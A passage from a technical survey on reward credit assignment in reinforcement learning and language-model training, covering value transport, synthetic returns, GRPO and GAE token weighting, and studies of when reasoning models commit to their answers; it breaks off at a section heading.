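An agent with a memory offers another clue to which steps mattered, namely the ones it looks up when it predicts a reward. Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value*, turn this into a rule called Temporal Value Transport. When the agent reads its memory strongly enough at a late time $t'$, the algorithm adds part of the predicted value at that point to the rewards of the remembered steps:

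$$r_t \leftarrow r_t + \alpha\, w_{t'}(t)\, \hat V_{t'+1}$$

Here $w_{t'}(t)$ is the attention on step $t$, and $\alpha$ is a discount, for example 0.9. Steps too close to $t'$ get nothing. The rule assumes that attention falls on the steps that caused the reward.

In the button example, predicting the reward requires remembering the first press. If all the attention goes to that press and the agent predicts a win, a first press to the left gets an extra 0.9. If attention spreads evenly over the first three steps, each gets an extra 0.3. The original reward stays in place, so the total reward changes and return-equivalence fails.

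Hung and colleagues used a task in which an agent could pick up a key, then collected apples for 30 seconds, and finally needed the key to open a door for a reward. Only the agent with value transport reliably learned to pick up the key. Simpler agents could also learn the task when the reward from apples varied little, so much of the difficulty came from variation in that reward. Value transport can hurt performance when a task needs no long-range credit, because accidental memory reads can assign value to irrelevant steps. On one of a set of ordinary tasks, the agent did slightly worse with value transport than without it. Hung and colleagues call the algorithm heuristic, and Harutyunyan and colleagues describe it as biased.

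Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment*, replace attention with a regression. A network predicts each reward from the current state and a sum of contributions from all earlier states:

$$r_t \approx b(s_t) + g(s_t)\sum_{k<t} c(s_k)$$

The gate $g$, between 0 and 1, determines when past contributions count. The agent then receives the learned contribution $c(s_t)$ as an extra reward as soon as it enters $s_t$. The method assumes that contributions add up and that they matter at only one later state. If the recorded state includes the latest press, the regression gives the right gaps in the button example.

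On a grid version of the key task, the synthetic return spiked when the agent picked up the key and stayed near zero while it collected apples. In the Atari game Skiing, where penalties for missed gates arrive only at the end, the best runs reached human performance in under 1.5 billion steps, compared with 43.5 billion for the previous record-holder. However, results varied considerably between random seeds.

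### Predicting success and causing it

So far, the agent has chosen each button independently. Suppose it now tends to repeat its first press at the second step. The second press still has no effect, but it now predicts the reward. The table gives the credit gaps at steps 1 and 2, assuming unlimited data. Hindsight credit here means the state-conditioned version, measured as an advantage, with earlier presses included in the state.

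| Rule | Independent presses | Second press repeats first 90% of the time | Second press always repeats first |
|---|---|---|---|
| RUDDER, exact shares | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Least squares | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | any split of 1 |
| IRCR, divided by four | 0.25 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.20 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| RRD with subsets of two | 0.50 and 0 | 0.42 and 0.29 | 0.38 and 0.38 |
| Diaster | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | any split of 1 |
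| Hindsight credit | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Synthetic Returns | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | any split of 1 |

IRCR credits the second press because it usually occurs in the same episodes as the first. It could do this even if the second press were harmful. If pressing left at step 2 lowered the reward by 0.1, episodes with that press would still average 0.8 under the 90 percent habit, against 0.1 for episodes without it. IRCR would favour the harmful press until the agent had explored enough exceptions to the habit. Least squares needs only a modest number of exceptions to separate the effects of the two presses, but it can't separate them without any. Raposo and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their method, where nothing determines which state gets the credit if several predict the same reward.

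More episodes don't help if later states repeat the information. This is the explaining-away problem, which also affects RUDDER. For example, if pressing left on the first step yields a key that stays visible, IRCR gives each of the four steps in a winning episode 0.25, while least squares and Diaster can place the credit at any step.

Exact value changes and hindsight ratios avoid the error because they compare actions within the same state. Once the first press is known, repeating it doesn't change the chance of winning. But the comparison must include everything that influenced the agent's choice. If hindsight credit were calculated without the first press, a win would raise the probability of left at step 2 from 0.5 to 0.9 under the 90 percent habit, and the repeated press would wrongly receive credit.

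Zhang explains when such comparisons measure a causal effect. If one can restore the exact situation before an action, try an alternative, and continue both versions under the same conditions, the average difference in return is an unbiased estimate of the effect. Recorded episodes support the same conclusion only if nothing hidden influenced both the action and the outcome and the agent sometimes took each action.

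In Zhang's counterexample, a hidden coin flip determines which of two actions an agent takes, and the recorded reward is always 1. The record omits what the other action would have earned for each result of the flip. Those missing rewards could make the first action either better or worse than the second by half a point on average. Both possibilities fit the data, so no amount of recorded data can determine even the sign of the credit.

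### A causal test against RUDDER

*Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (Selvakumar, 2026) compared RUDDER with a method that tests directly for causal influence. The task is a four-brand version of the watchmaker example. Only the first decision matters, and the profit arrives 50 steps later, with noise from random transport costs. The method counts how often each part of the state changes after each action. If the rates differ significantly between actions, it treats that part as under the agent's control. It then averages the complete returns for each choice at the steps where such changes begin.

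Over 20 random seeds, this method needed a mean of 1,532 episodes to reach 95 percent correct decisions, and RUDDER needed 3,327. One of the method's runs took 7,757 episodes, and the other 19 took between 1,196 and 1,221. In all 20 runs, the method correctly identified the repair as the only part of the state that the action controlled.

The result supports looking for the decisive step before estimating its value, but it doesn't show how much the causal test itself helps. The transport costs begin only after the decision, so ordinary Monte Carlo averages for each brand and choice could use the same episodes just as efficiently, and the comparison doesn't include that baseline. The test also needs a state made up of a few parts that can be tracked separately. Selvakumar considers the test intractable for agents that work in language, and uses a fixed rule to select their important steps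 instead.

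## Does the way the reward is spread change which tokens are reinforced?

Uniform credit and exact redistribution can give the same token very different weights, but on average they change the model in the same way and differ only in noise. This equality depends on how a training method turns shares of the reward into token weights, and it does not hold for several common methods. Some of these train the opening of a response much more strongly than the rest, and others hardly train the opening at all.

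### Share, value change and advantage

In plain text, a token's optimal share under RUDDER, its value change and its advantage are the same number, apart from the prompt's value in the first share. Let $V_t$ be the prefix value after token $t$, so that $V_0$ is the value of the prompt alone and $V_T$ is the reward $R$. The number is then

$$D_t = V_t - V_{t-1}$$

Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, show that a token's advantage equals the change in value when a checker marks responses right or wrong. In this setting, $D_t$ is how much the token changes the probability of success.

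Value changes add up to the difference between the reward and its initial expectation, because all the values in between cancel:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_t = R - V_0$$

At every position they average zero, since $V_{t-1}$ is already the average of $V_t$ over all the tokens the model might write next. A token can only have a positive value change if the model might have written a worse one in its place. The average is zero whatever the earlier text was, so value changes at different positions are uncorrelated, and their variances add up to the variance of the reward:

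$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\big[D_t^2\big]$$

If the reward is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, this total is $p(1-p)$. *When to Stop Penalizing Actions?* (Zhao, Zhao et al., 2026) shows that from any later point, where the chance of success is $P$, the remaining squared value changes add up to $P(1-P)$ on average. A response that starts with a 50 percent chance of success has a total of 0.25 to divide among its tokens. If its opening raises the chance to 95 percent, less than 0.05 remains for everything that follows. An early commitment that nearly settles the outcome therefore leaves little credit or blame for the rest of the response.

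### Why the expected gradient is the same

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, proves which part of a terminal reward reaches the gradient at each position. Young states the theorem for a score of how harmful a response is and uses it to explain why safety training mostly changes the opening words, but the proof uses nothing specific to harm. Let $z_t = \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ be the change in parameters that makes token $t$ more likely. For any terminal reward,

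$$\nabla J = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(V_t, z_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big] = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\big[D_t\, z_t\big]$$

The expected gradient at a position depends only on how the choice of token there changes the expected reward. If every possible next token leads to the same expected reward, the expected gradient there is zero.

The proof splits the reward into $V_0$ plus all the value changes and multiplies each part by $z_t$. The value $V_0$ and the value changes before position $t$ are fixed by the time the model chooses token $t$, and $z_t$ averages zero over that choice, so these products average zero. The value changes after position $t$ average zero whichever token the model chose, so their products also average zero, leaving only $D_t z_t$.

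Uniform credit multiplies $z_t$ by $R - b$, and exact redistribution multiplies it by $D_t$. By the theorem, the two have the same expected gradient at every position. The difference between the two weights is pure noise. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) calls it "aliased credit", meaning the contributions of all the other tokens, which uniform credit adds to each token's own. With $b = V_0$, the split is

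$$R - V_0 = D_t + \sum_{s \neq t} D_s$$

This noise can be very large. If 1,000 tokens contributed equally to a reward variance of 0.25, the variance of each token's weight would be 1,000 times as large under uniform credit as under exact redistribution. Jang adds that, in the worst case, the gradient noise for a whole response grows with the square of its length, because errors at different tokens can add up.

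Pang and Wang prove a version of the equality for GRPO. For large groups, and without clipping or a penalty for drifting from the starting model, GRPO's expected gradient on a prompt is the true gradient divided by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the model's success rate on that prompt. Estimating the mean and standard deviation from a finite group adds an error that shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the group's size.

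This seems to contradict *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026), which derives the same algorithm and finds a "credit assignment failure", in which the filler in a successful response gets as much credit as the decisive step. Across many responses, however, the same filler also appears in failures, where it gets a negative weight, while the decisive step appears mostly in successes. The failure the paper describes is one of efficiency, which matters because training never sees enough responses for the noise to vanish.

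Uniform credit can still teach a model which method to use. Pang and Wang trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a variant of GRPO on puzzles that give a function's code and one of its outputs and ask for inputs that produce that output. The model could work backwards from the output or try inputs one after another. They then added puzzles with exactly one solution, for which trial and error is a poor method. On unfamiliar functions of the hardest kind, the proportion of responses that worked backwards rose from 48 to 93 percent, averaged over three runs, although each response received a single score and no step was rewarded separately. The new puzzles also gave direct practice in working backwards, so the result does not isolate the effect of credit.

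The theorem also implies that uniform credit adds only noise once the text so far has determined the reward, because every later value change is zero and so is the expected gradient at every later position. Later tokens may still change as a side effect, since all positions share the same parameters, but Young shows that these changes are unrelated to the reward. If a response has committed to a wrong answer and cannot recover, GRPO still penalises every later token. Zhao and colleagues prove that dropping this penalty leaves the expected update unchanged and cannot increase its variance.

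They tested the idea on robots that act on camera images and written instructions. A second model analysed the video of each failed attempt and located the last error from which the robot did not recover. Training then penalised the robot's actions only up to that error. Average success over seven tasks was higher than with ordinary GRPO. The proof does not fully cover this experiment, because it requires a rule that uses only past events, whereas the second model used video of the whole attempt.

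### Guessing or working it out

Suppose a model opens half of its responses by guessing immediately and the other half by working the problem out. Guessing succeeds 40 percent of the time, and working the problem out succeeds 60 percent of the time. The value of the prompt is therefore 0.5, which we use as the baseline. The table gives the weight on the opening, treated as a single token.

| Opening | Result | How often | Uniform credit | Exact credit |
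|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | correct | 20% | +0.5 | −0.1 |
| Guess | wrong | 30% | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Work it out | correct | 30% | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| Work it out | wrong | 20% | −0.5 | +0.1 |

Uniform credit rewards a lucky guess with +0.5. Exact credit gives the same guess −0.1, because guessing lowered the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.4, and assigns the remaining +0.6 to the later tokens that turned out to be right. But guesses fail more often than they succeed, so their average weight under uniform credit is

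$$0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times (-0.5) = -0.1$$

They get the same amount under exact credit. By the same calculation, worked answers average +0.1 under both rules. The model therefore learns to guess less under either rule, and would learn to guess more if guessing were the more successful opening.

Under uniform credit, it takes many samples to show that guessing is penalized on average. A guess gets either +0.5 or −0.5, with a mean of −0.1 and a variance of 0.24. The mean is two standard errors below zero when $2\sqrt{0.24/n} = 0.1$, or $n = 96$ guesses. A GRPO group of sixteen responses contains about eight guesses. If it contains exactly eight, there is a 14 percent chance that the guesses do better than the worked answers, and the update then makes guessing more likely. There is another 14 percent chance of a tie, which leaves the choice between the two openings unchanged.

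Exact credit would need only one guess, but it relies on success rates that training must first estimate. Estimating them by sampling continuations from each opening would take about as many responses as it saves. A learned predictor can do better only if it applies what it has learned from other prompts, or if it detects lucky and unlucky events later in the response, as RUDDER's LSTM did in The Choice. Redistribution helps to the extent that the predictor has information that the current group of responses does not provide.

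### Rules that change the expected gradient

Redistributions with the same total reward have the same optimal policies, but their expected gradients can differ. For the expected gradients to match, the average weight on token $t$, given the text up to and including it, must equal $V_t$ (the expected total reward given that text) minus an amount fixed before the token was chosen. That amount acts as a baseline and adds nothing to the expected gradient.

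Mishra and colleagues calculate that when every turn of a conversation earns a reward, GRPO's weights contain an error that grows with each turn. By this test, the error adds noise but leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because it consists of rewards already received and the difference between two values that were fixed before the current turn.

When rewards are 1 or 0, a simple measure of the distortion follows from a result of Zhao and colleagues. If a token's weight depends only on the outcome and the text before the token, the rule multiplies the correct gradient at that position by the weight after a success minus the weight after a failure. Under uniform credit, this difference is $(1-b) - (0-b) = 1$ everywhere. If it varies between positions, the model learns some parts of the response faster than it should.

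**Reward-to-go.** Suppose first that each share depends only on the text up to its own token, as in RUDDER with differences of predictions. The reward-to-go is then the full reward minus shares that were fixed before the token, so the expected gradient is correct even if the predictor is bad. In the counting problem, a network that relied on the last line gave the decisive method at step 4 a share of zero. The reward-to-go at that step is still 0.75 after a correct answer and −0.25 after a wrong one. The bad predictor has failed to remove noise, but the difference between the two outcomes is still 1, the same as with the full reward.

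Even shares fail the test. If each of $T$ tokens gets $R/T$, the shares of early tokens depend on a result that only later tokens will settle, and leaving those shares out of the reward-to-go removes part of the signal. Token $t$ ends up with the weight

$$w_t = \frac{T-t+1}{T}\,R$$

In a response of $T$ tokens, the first token gets the whole reward and the last gets $1/T$ of it. With 100 tokens, the rule therefore trains the first token 100 times as strongly as the last, relative to the correct gradient. This makes the model learn its openings far faster than the tokens that follow, though it does not reverse any preference when all responses have the same length.

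**Each token's own share.** Arjona-Medina and colleagues also propose using the redistributed reward itself as the weight in a policy gradient. This removes the noise from later tokens, and it is correct if the redistribution is optimal. Otherwise the predictor's mistakes carry over into the gradient. In the counting problem, the method at step 4 would get no training signal if the network that relied on the last line redistributed the reward. The extreme case is the original terminal reward, a redistribution that puts everything on the last token. With these weights the opening never gets a training signal, although the total reward and the best policies are unchanged.

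With even shares, the same scheme gives every token $R/T$. This is uniform credit on a smaller scale if all responses have the same length. If lengths vary, training maximises the expected reward per token, which favours short answers.

*S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate rule of this kind for preference scores. It divides the score among the sentences of a response, according to how much the score changes when a sentence is replaced with alternatives, and then divides each sentence's share among its tokens. The fractions are all positive and sum to one, so a harmful sentence in a well-rated response still gets a positive share, even though its value change would be negative. Chen and colleagues argue that preference scores are too noisy to support very fine distinctions, so they do not aim for exact credit. They report more stable training.

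**Fading value changes.** Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) is the formula by which PPO combines predicted value changes, shrinking later ones by the factor $\lambda$:

$$w_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} \lambda^{l}\, \hat D_{t+l}$$

Here $\hat D$ is the change in value according to the value network, with the true reward in place of the last prediction. If the network is exact, every later change averages zero, and any $\lambda$ gives the correct expected gradient. If the network predicts the same number $b$ everywhere, the only change comes at the end, and the weight is $\lambda^{T-t}(R-b)$. With $\lambda = 0.95$, a token 100 steps before the end then gets 0.6 percent of the weight it should have. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) describes the choice of $\lambda$ as a compromise, because low values reduce noise but add the value network's errors.

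A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 shrinks the reward for every step of delay, which changes the goal of training as well as the estimate. With $\gamma = 0.999$, a 200-token answer that succeeds half of the time is worth $0.999^{200} \times 0.5 \approx 0.41$, while a 1,000-token answer that succeeds 90 percent of the time is worth $0.999^{1000} \times 0.9 \approx 0.33$. Training should therefore favor the short answer unless the more reliable one takes fewer than about 790 tokens. Language model training usually avoids this by setting $\gamma$ to 1, but a value of 0.99 or 0.999 carried over from games or robotics would directly reward early commitment.

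The table gives the weights for a correct response of 100 tokens with a reward of 1. It leaves out baselines, and the uninformative value network predicts zero throughout. Wrong responses get a weight of zero under every rule except exact shares. So if all responses are 100 tokens long, the numbers outside the exact shares row are also the factors by which each rule scales the correct gradient.

| Rule | First token | Middle token | Last token | Expected gradient |
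|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform credit | 1 | 1 | 1 | correct |
| Exact shares, each token its own | its value change | its value change | its value change | correct |
| Even shares, each token its own | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | correct direction if lengths are equal |
| Even shares, reward-to-go | 1 | 0.51 | 0.01 | opening dominates |
| All on the last token, each token its own | 0 | 0 | 1 | opening never trained |
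| GAE, λ = 0.95, uninformative values | 0.006 | 0.08 | 1 | opening barely trained |
| Discount of 0.999 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 1 | short answers favoured |

### Fading credit in long chains of thought

Real value networks fall somewhere between exact and completely uninformative, so the effect of $\lambda$ has to be measured. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics using PPO with the usual $\lambda = 0.95$. The model wrote shorter and shorter responses and did not improve. Its accuracy on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition, was 5.6 percent, compared with 35.8 percent for GRPO.

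They found two causes, both in the value network. First, developers often initialise it from the reward model, which has only learned to score finished responses and gives low scores to unfinished ones. The predicted value therefore rises as the response grows, regardless of the text's quality. Early tokens have more of these false gains ahead of them, so they got the highest weights. Yuan and colleagues conclude that this made the model favour early tokens and stop sooner. Their explanation is incomplete, because a bonus that depended only on position would cancel like any baseline. The false gains must also have differed between the tokens available at the same position, or have acted through noise and clipping.

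The second cause was that hardly any of the final reward reached the value network's predictions for early tokens, because the network learned from targets that used the same $\lambda$. Yuan and colleagues first trained the value network on responses from a fixed model, then used $\lambda = 1$ for its targets while keeping a lower $\lambda$ for the token weights. Accuracy rose to 29.4 percent with the first change alone and to 41.9 percent with both.

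They then varied the $\lambda$ in the token weights, keeping the improved value network:

| λ for the token weights | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3% |
| 0.95 | 41.3% |
| 0.99 | 41.9% |
| 1.0 | 29.4% |

At $\lambda = 1$ the value network adds no bias to the weights, but this setting gave the worst of the four results. Once the value network's predictions are reasonably good, giving distant value changes less weight removes more noise than signal. So the same $\lambda$ of 0.95 can leave the opening with too little credit or help train it, depending on the value network.

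An arbitrary value function adds no bias to the policy gradient only at $\lambda = 1$, though Yuan and colleagues also argue that this holds at any $\lambda$. Their derivation correctly drops the predicted value before the token, which is a baseline, but the formula also contains predicted values after the token, and these depend on which token the model sampled. The uninformative network in the table is a counterexample to their claim, since it shrinks the opening's expected gradient by a factor of more than 100.

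*Segmental Advantage Estimation* (Gong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) responds to this bias by letting credit fade only at the boundaries between segments of a response. The method places a boundary wherever the model wrote a token it had given a probability below 20 percent, since such tokens often mark a new step in the reasoning. If a boundary occurs every 50 tokens, $\lambda$ is 0.95 and the value network is uninformative, the first token of a 1,000-token response would keep about 36 percent of its proper weight, compared with almost none under ordinary GAE.

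They compared the method with three alternatives on an 8-billion-parameter model, averaging accuracy over four sets of competition problems. One alternative raises $\lambda$ with response length $l$, using $\lambda = 1 - 1/(0.2\,l)$. This gives $\lambda = 0.95$ at 100 tokens. In longer responses, the first token keeps about 0.7 percent of its weight if the value network is uninformative.

| Method | Average accuracy |
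|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.1% |
| PPO, λ = 1 | 38.8% |
| PPO, λ rising with length | 38.9% |
| Segmental estimation | 41.0% |

GRPO became unstable, so its figure comes from an earlier point in training. To check the weights directly, Gong and colleagues sampled 32 continuations from the start and from the end of many stretches of text and took the difference in success rate as the true value change. Their weights correlated better with this change than GAE's did at any $\lambda$ they tried. Across methods, better correlation also went with better accuracy.

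The theory behind the method is weaker than these results. Gong and colleagues prove that longer segments lower an upper bound on the bias, assuming that all segments are equally long and that prediction errors can grow exponentially with distance from the end. In preliminary experiments, however, equal segments did not make learning more efficient. The benefit seems to depend on placing segment boundaries where the model faced a real choice, which can include an early commitment.

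### How practical GRPO departs from plain uniform credit

GRPO as developers use it adds several operations to plain uniform credit, and each moves the expected update away from the true gradient.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation changes how much weight each prompt gets. The weight is 2 for a prompt with a 50 percent success rate and about 4.6 for one with a 95 percent success rate. This matters when one habit affects many prompts. Suppose that guessing immediately raises success by 2 percentage points on a 95 percent prompt and lowers it by 4 points on a 50 percent prompt. If the two kinds of prompt are equally common, guessing lowers overall success. But after the division, its benefit counts as $0.02 \times 4.6 = 0.09$ and its harm as $0.04 \times 2 = 0.08$, so training encourages guessing.

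Length normalisation has a different effect. Dividing each response's update by its own length gives the opening of a correct 100-token response ten times the weight of the opening of a correct 1,000-token response. If both responses are wrong, the opening of the longer one is penalised a tenth as much. This favours openings that lead to short responses among correct answers and long responses among wrong ones. Other versions, such as the one in *Self-Credit* (2026), divide by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token in the group has the same scale.

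Clipping limits how far one round of updates can move a token's probability. With a limit of 20 percent, an opening the model uses half the time can rise to 60 percent in one round, while one it uses 1 percent of the time can rise only to 1.2 percent. A rare but better opening therefore needs many rounds to catch up. *Self-Credit* points out that although clipping makes updates unequal across tokens, the inequality does not reflect what each action contributed to the outcome.

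Another departure occurs when the model that wrote the responses is slightly older than the one being trained. Most implementations correct for this token by token, multiplying each token's update by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. Han and Hu show that the result is the gradient of a substitute objective rather than of the true expected reward. The correction leaves out any change in the probability of the preceding text. If an opening has become twice as likely since the responses were written, the tokens after it are still weighted as though its probability had not changed. Correcting for the whole response would solve this, but it requires multiplying the ratios of all the tokens, and over a long response the product can vary by several orders of magnitude.

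Some variants deliberately change the weights within a response. *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO* (2026) reduces the weight of tokens at which the model was very uncertain, but only in failed responses, on the grounds that the direction of the update is least reliable there. The choice between guessing and working the problem out is maximally uncertain because the model is equally likely to do either. If the variant halved the penalty there, a success would give the opening +0.5 and a failure −0.25. The difference would be 0.75 instead of 1, so the model would still learn to guess less, but a quarter more slowly.

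## When do language models commit, and how much do their first moves decide?

The weight training gives to a response's opening matters most when the opening determines the outcome. Researchers stop responses early to see when the answer settles, and edit early text to see how the rest changes. Models often settle on an answer long before they finish reasoning, and sometimes before they start. An early error can make a model fail a hard problem, but on easy problems models mostly still reach the right answer.

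### Forcing an answer early

Forced-answer probing makes a model answer partway through its reasoning. The researcher cuts off a finished response after a given sentence, adds the marker that normally ends the reasoning, and writes the start of an answer, such as "Therefore, the final answer is", for the model to complete. Repeating this after every sentence, and once with no reasoning at all, shows when the model's answer last changed.

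If the model always picks its most probable token, letting it continue from each point would only reproduce the rest of the original response. As Zhang and colleagues point out, getting the same answer every time would then prove nothing.

Studies define the commitment point differently. Datta and colleagues use the last change of answer, Scalena and colleagues use the sentence that most increases the model's confidence, and *Drop the Act* (2026) uses the first cut at which the forced answer is correct. If the correct answer is 33 and the forced answers after four sentences are 33, 41, 33 and 33, *Drop the Act* puts the commitment at the first sentence, while the last change puts it at the third. If a response gives 33 at an early cut and then settles on 41, *Drop the Act* still puts the commitment at the 33. It records no commitment point only if no forced answer is ever correct. In both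 cases, its measure misses premature commitment to a wrong answer.

Forced answers also change briefly and then revert. On multiple-choice and numeric questions, Datta and colleagues found that this happened about three times per response, with each change lasting at most three sentences. They therefore also computed a smoothed sequence that accepts a new answer only after it has lasted several sentences. Without smoothing, a brief change near the end can make the commitment look much later than it was.

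### Measuring the preference at every token

The finite-answer method of Zhang and colleagues tracks the model's preference without making it write an answer. It works when there are only a few possible answers. At each token before the answer appears, the method calculates how probable the model finds each answer as the next thing to write, using fixed wordings such as "Verdict: yes". For a yes-or-no question, the preference is

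$$\delta_t = \log P(\text{yes} \mid x, y_{\leq t}) - \log P(\text{no} \mid x, y_{\leq t})$$

A positive number means the preference is for yes, and a negative one means it is for no. The preference counts as settled once it favours the eventual answer by at least 2, a split of 88 to 12 percent, and does not flip again. The lead is the number of tokens between that point and answer onset, when a program can first read the answer.

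When the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B filled in short templates, its preference settled an average of 17 to 20 tokens before the answer appeared if the question was whether a sum is even, and 31 tokens before if it was which of two sums is larger. In a rerun with tighter control of the output format, these leads shrank to between 3.5 and 4.7 tokens for the first question and 13.7 for the second, so the length of the lead evidently depends on the template.

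A model can strongly prefer an answer early on without having committed to it. Zhang and colleagues tried a rule that stopped as soon as the margin reached 2 and the preference had held for three tokens. On the even-or-odd tasks, it predicted the eventual answer about 52 percent of the time, barely better than chance. In the rerun, rules tuned on other responses to the same task were right at least 89 percent of the time.

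### How early answers settle

Estimates of when models commit vary widely, partly because the studies include different kinds of responses. Pan, Xu and Shen (2026), in *The Image Still Has a Say*, looked only at wrong answers to multiple-choice questions about images. They scored the options at five points, from before the reasoning began to when it ended. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* covers an agent that can move in four directions through a small grid with walls, a key and a locked door, and that reasons before each step.

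| Study | Model | Responses included | When the preference settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datta and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | all, over four kinds of task | no change at all in 68% of queries |
| Scalena and colleagues | Gemma 4 (26B) | those where reasoning helped | often after 13–23% of the reasoning |
| Scalena and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b | those where reasoning helped | after 43–68% of the reasoning |
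| *The belief-action gap in language model agents* | gpt-oss-20b | all moves in 95 runs | median of 49% of the reasoning |
| Pan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | wrong answers only | by the midpoint in 33.8% of errors |

The 68 percent is an average over different kinds of tasks. When Qwen3-4B had to select a tool, its choice almost never changed. On multiple-choice questions, the answer it gave with no reasoning stayed the same at every cut in about half of cases. Scalena and colleagues excluded questions that the model already answered correctly without reasoning and those where reasoning raised its confidence only a little, so their percentages cover only responses in which reasoning could make a difference. Among those responses, the timing varied more by model than by task.

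In the errors that Pan and colleagues studied, the correct option was slightly ahead before any reasoning, with an average score of 0.285 against 0.268 for the option the model eventually chose. After a quarter of the reasoning, the wrong option led by 0.285 to 0.266. The sample contains only wrong answers, so the lead had to reverse at some point, and the useful finding is how early it did. Without the same figures for correct answers, we can't tell whether settling early makes errors more likely.

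Two of the studies used gpt-oss-20b and found different patterns. On competition mathematics, the largest rise in confidence within a response was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so a single sentence usually settled the answer. In the grid, the model's preferred move changed six times on average before it settled. The average probability of the eventual move rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. Averaging over many decisions would make sudden jumps look like a gradual rise, but it would not explain the six changes of preference.

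Models tend to commit later in longer responses, even as a proportion of length. In the grid, the median commitment point came after 32 percent of the reasoning in the shortest quarter of responses and after 60 percent in the longest. On the mathematics problems, responses in which gpt-oss-20b made a confident but temporary guess before its final answer averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for those that went straight to the final answer. The extra length therefore partly reflects the model still choosing between answers. Models still write a good deal after committing, with a median of 524 tokens per move in the grid and an average of 760 tokens per query in the tests by Datta and colleagues.

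### What a forced answer leaves open

A forced answer shows what the model can say when stopped, which may differ from what it was relying on. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) notes that the network runs a few more times between the cut and the answer and can use those runs to combine information from the earlier text, so the interruption itself may cause the model to work out an answer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) discards replies that return to reasoning instead of answering. This keeps new calculations out of the data, but it may also remove the cases where the model was least settled on an answer.

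A related weakness of the finite-answer method is that its result depends on how the researcher words the possible answers. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the full answer line with a bare "yes" or "no", the preferred answer stayed the same at 89 to 100 percent of positions, depending on the task.

Text after the commitment point may also have been useful. A check that passes leaves the answer unchanged, but it would have changed the answer if it had failed. The forced answers for one response can't show this. *Drop the Act* likewise separates two questions: whether a model keeps writing after its answer is recoverable, and whether the written steps caused the answer.

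Scalena and colleagues tested the influence of the later text directly by changing numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to problems from AIME, the competition mathematics exam. When they changed a fifth of the numbers before the commitment and cut the response there, the model kept its original answer in 61 percent of runs. When they changed a fifth of the numbers after the commitment, it kept the answer in 95 percent. They conclude that the later steps have little or no influence. But the comparison favours that conclusion, because the runs with late changes still had the early reasoning intact, while the runs with early changes had no later text that could correct the errors. Even so, changing half of the later numbers altered the answer in 28 percent of runs.

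### Changing the first step

Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, sampled 64 solutions to each of 60 AIME problems from two reasoning models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They treated everything before the first "Alternatively" as the first step and made the model give an answer at that point. They report that the 7-billion-parameter model's final accuracy dropped 40 percent when this first answer was wrong. Problem difficulty could explain part of the link, because harder problems make both the first and final answers more likely to be wrong. However, accuracy dropped 33 percent on easier problems and 43 percent on harder ones, which suggests that difficulty does not explain all of it.

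To test for a causal effect, Liao and colleagues took the closing summary of a correct solution, removed the sentences that revealed the answer, and placed it at the start of new reasoning. In the altered version, they replaced any remaining mention of the answer with a number that differed from it by 1 or 10. They then added the word "Alternatively" and let the model continue.

| Model | Accuracy after the correct summary | Accuracy after the altered summary |
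|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.8% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4% | 37.0% |

The drop is large, but a summary of a finished solution differs greatly from a normal opening. The correct version gives the model most of the derivation, and the altered version attaches a wrong result to a sound derivation. The experiment measures how readily models rely on an apparently complete solution. Liao and colleagues also built a benchmark that pairs questions with faulty first steps. Across eight models, performance on it fell by at most 11.4 percent.

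In the grid study, the researchers combined the prompt from one decision with the start of the reasoning from another, then forced the model to choose a move immediately. The move from the decision that supplied the reasoning got an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the move from the decision that supplied the prompt got 0.13 to 0.17. This held whether they transplanted 10, 50 or 90 percent of the reasoning. The first tenth of a response can apparently redirect a decision, though the model had no chance to continue reasoning and correct for the mismatch. The effect is surprisingly strong, given that the eventual move had an average probability of only 0.35 during the first tenth of ordinary responses.

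A commitment point describes how a response develops without interference, since new text can overturn even a settled preference. When the researchers added a sentence claiming that the second-ranked move was correct, the model switched to it in every case where the eventual move had a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5 percent of cases where that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preference in 9.6 percent of cases. Pan and colleagues changed answers without changing any text, by shifting some of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's attention from the reasoning to the image while it wrote its final line. This corrected 7.2 to 17.8 percent of wrong answers, depending on the benchmark, and made 1.4 to 3.4 percent of correct ones wrong.

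### Errors at different positions

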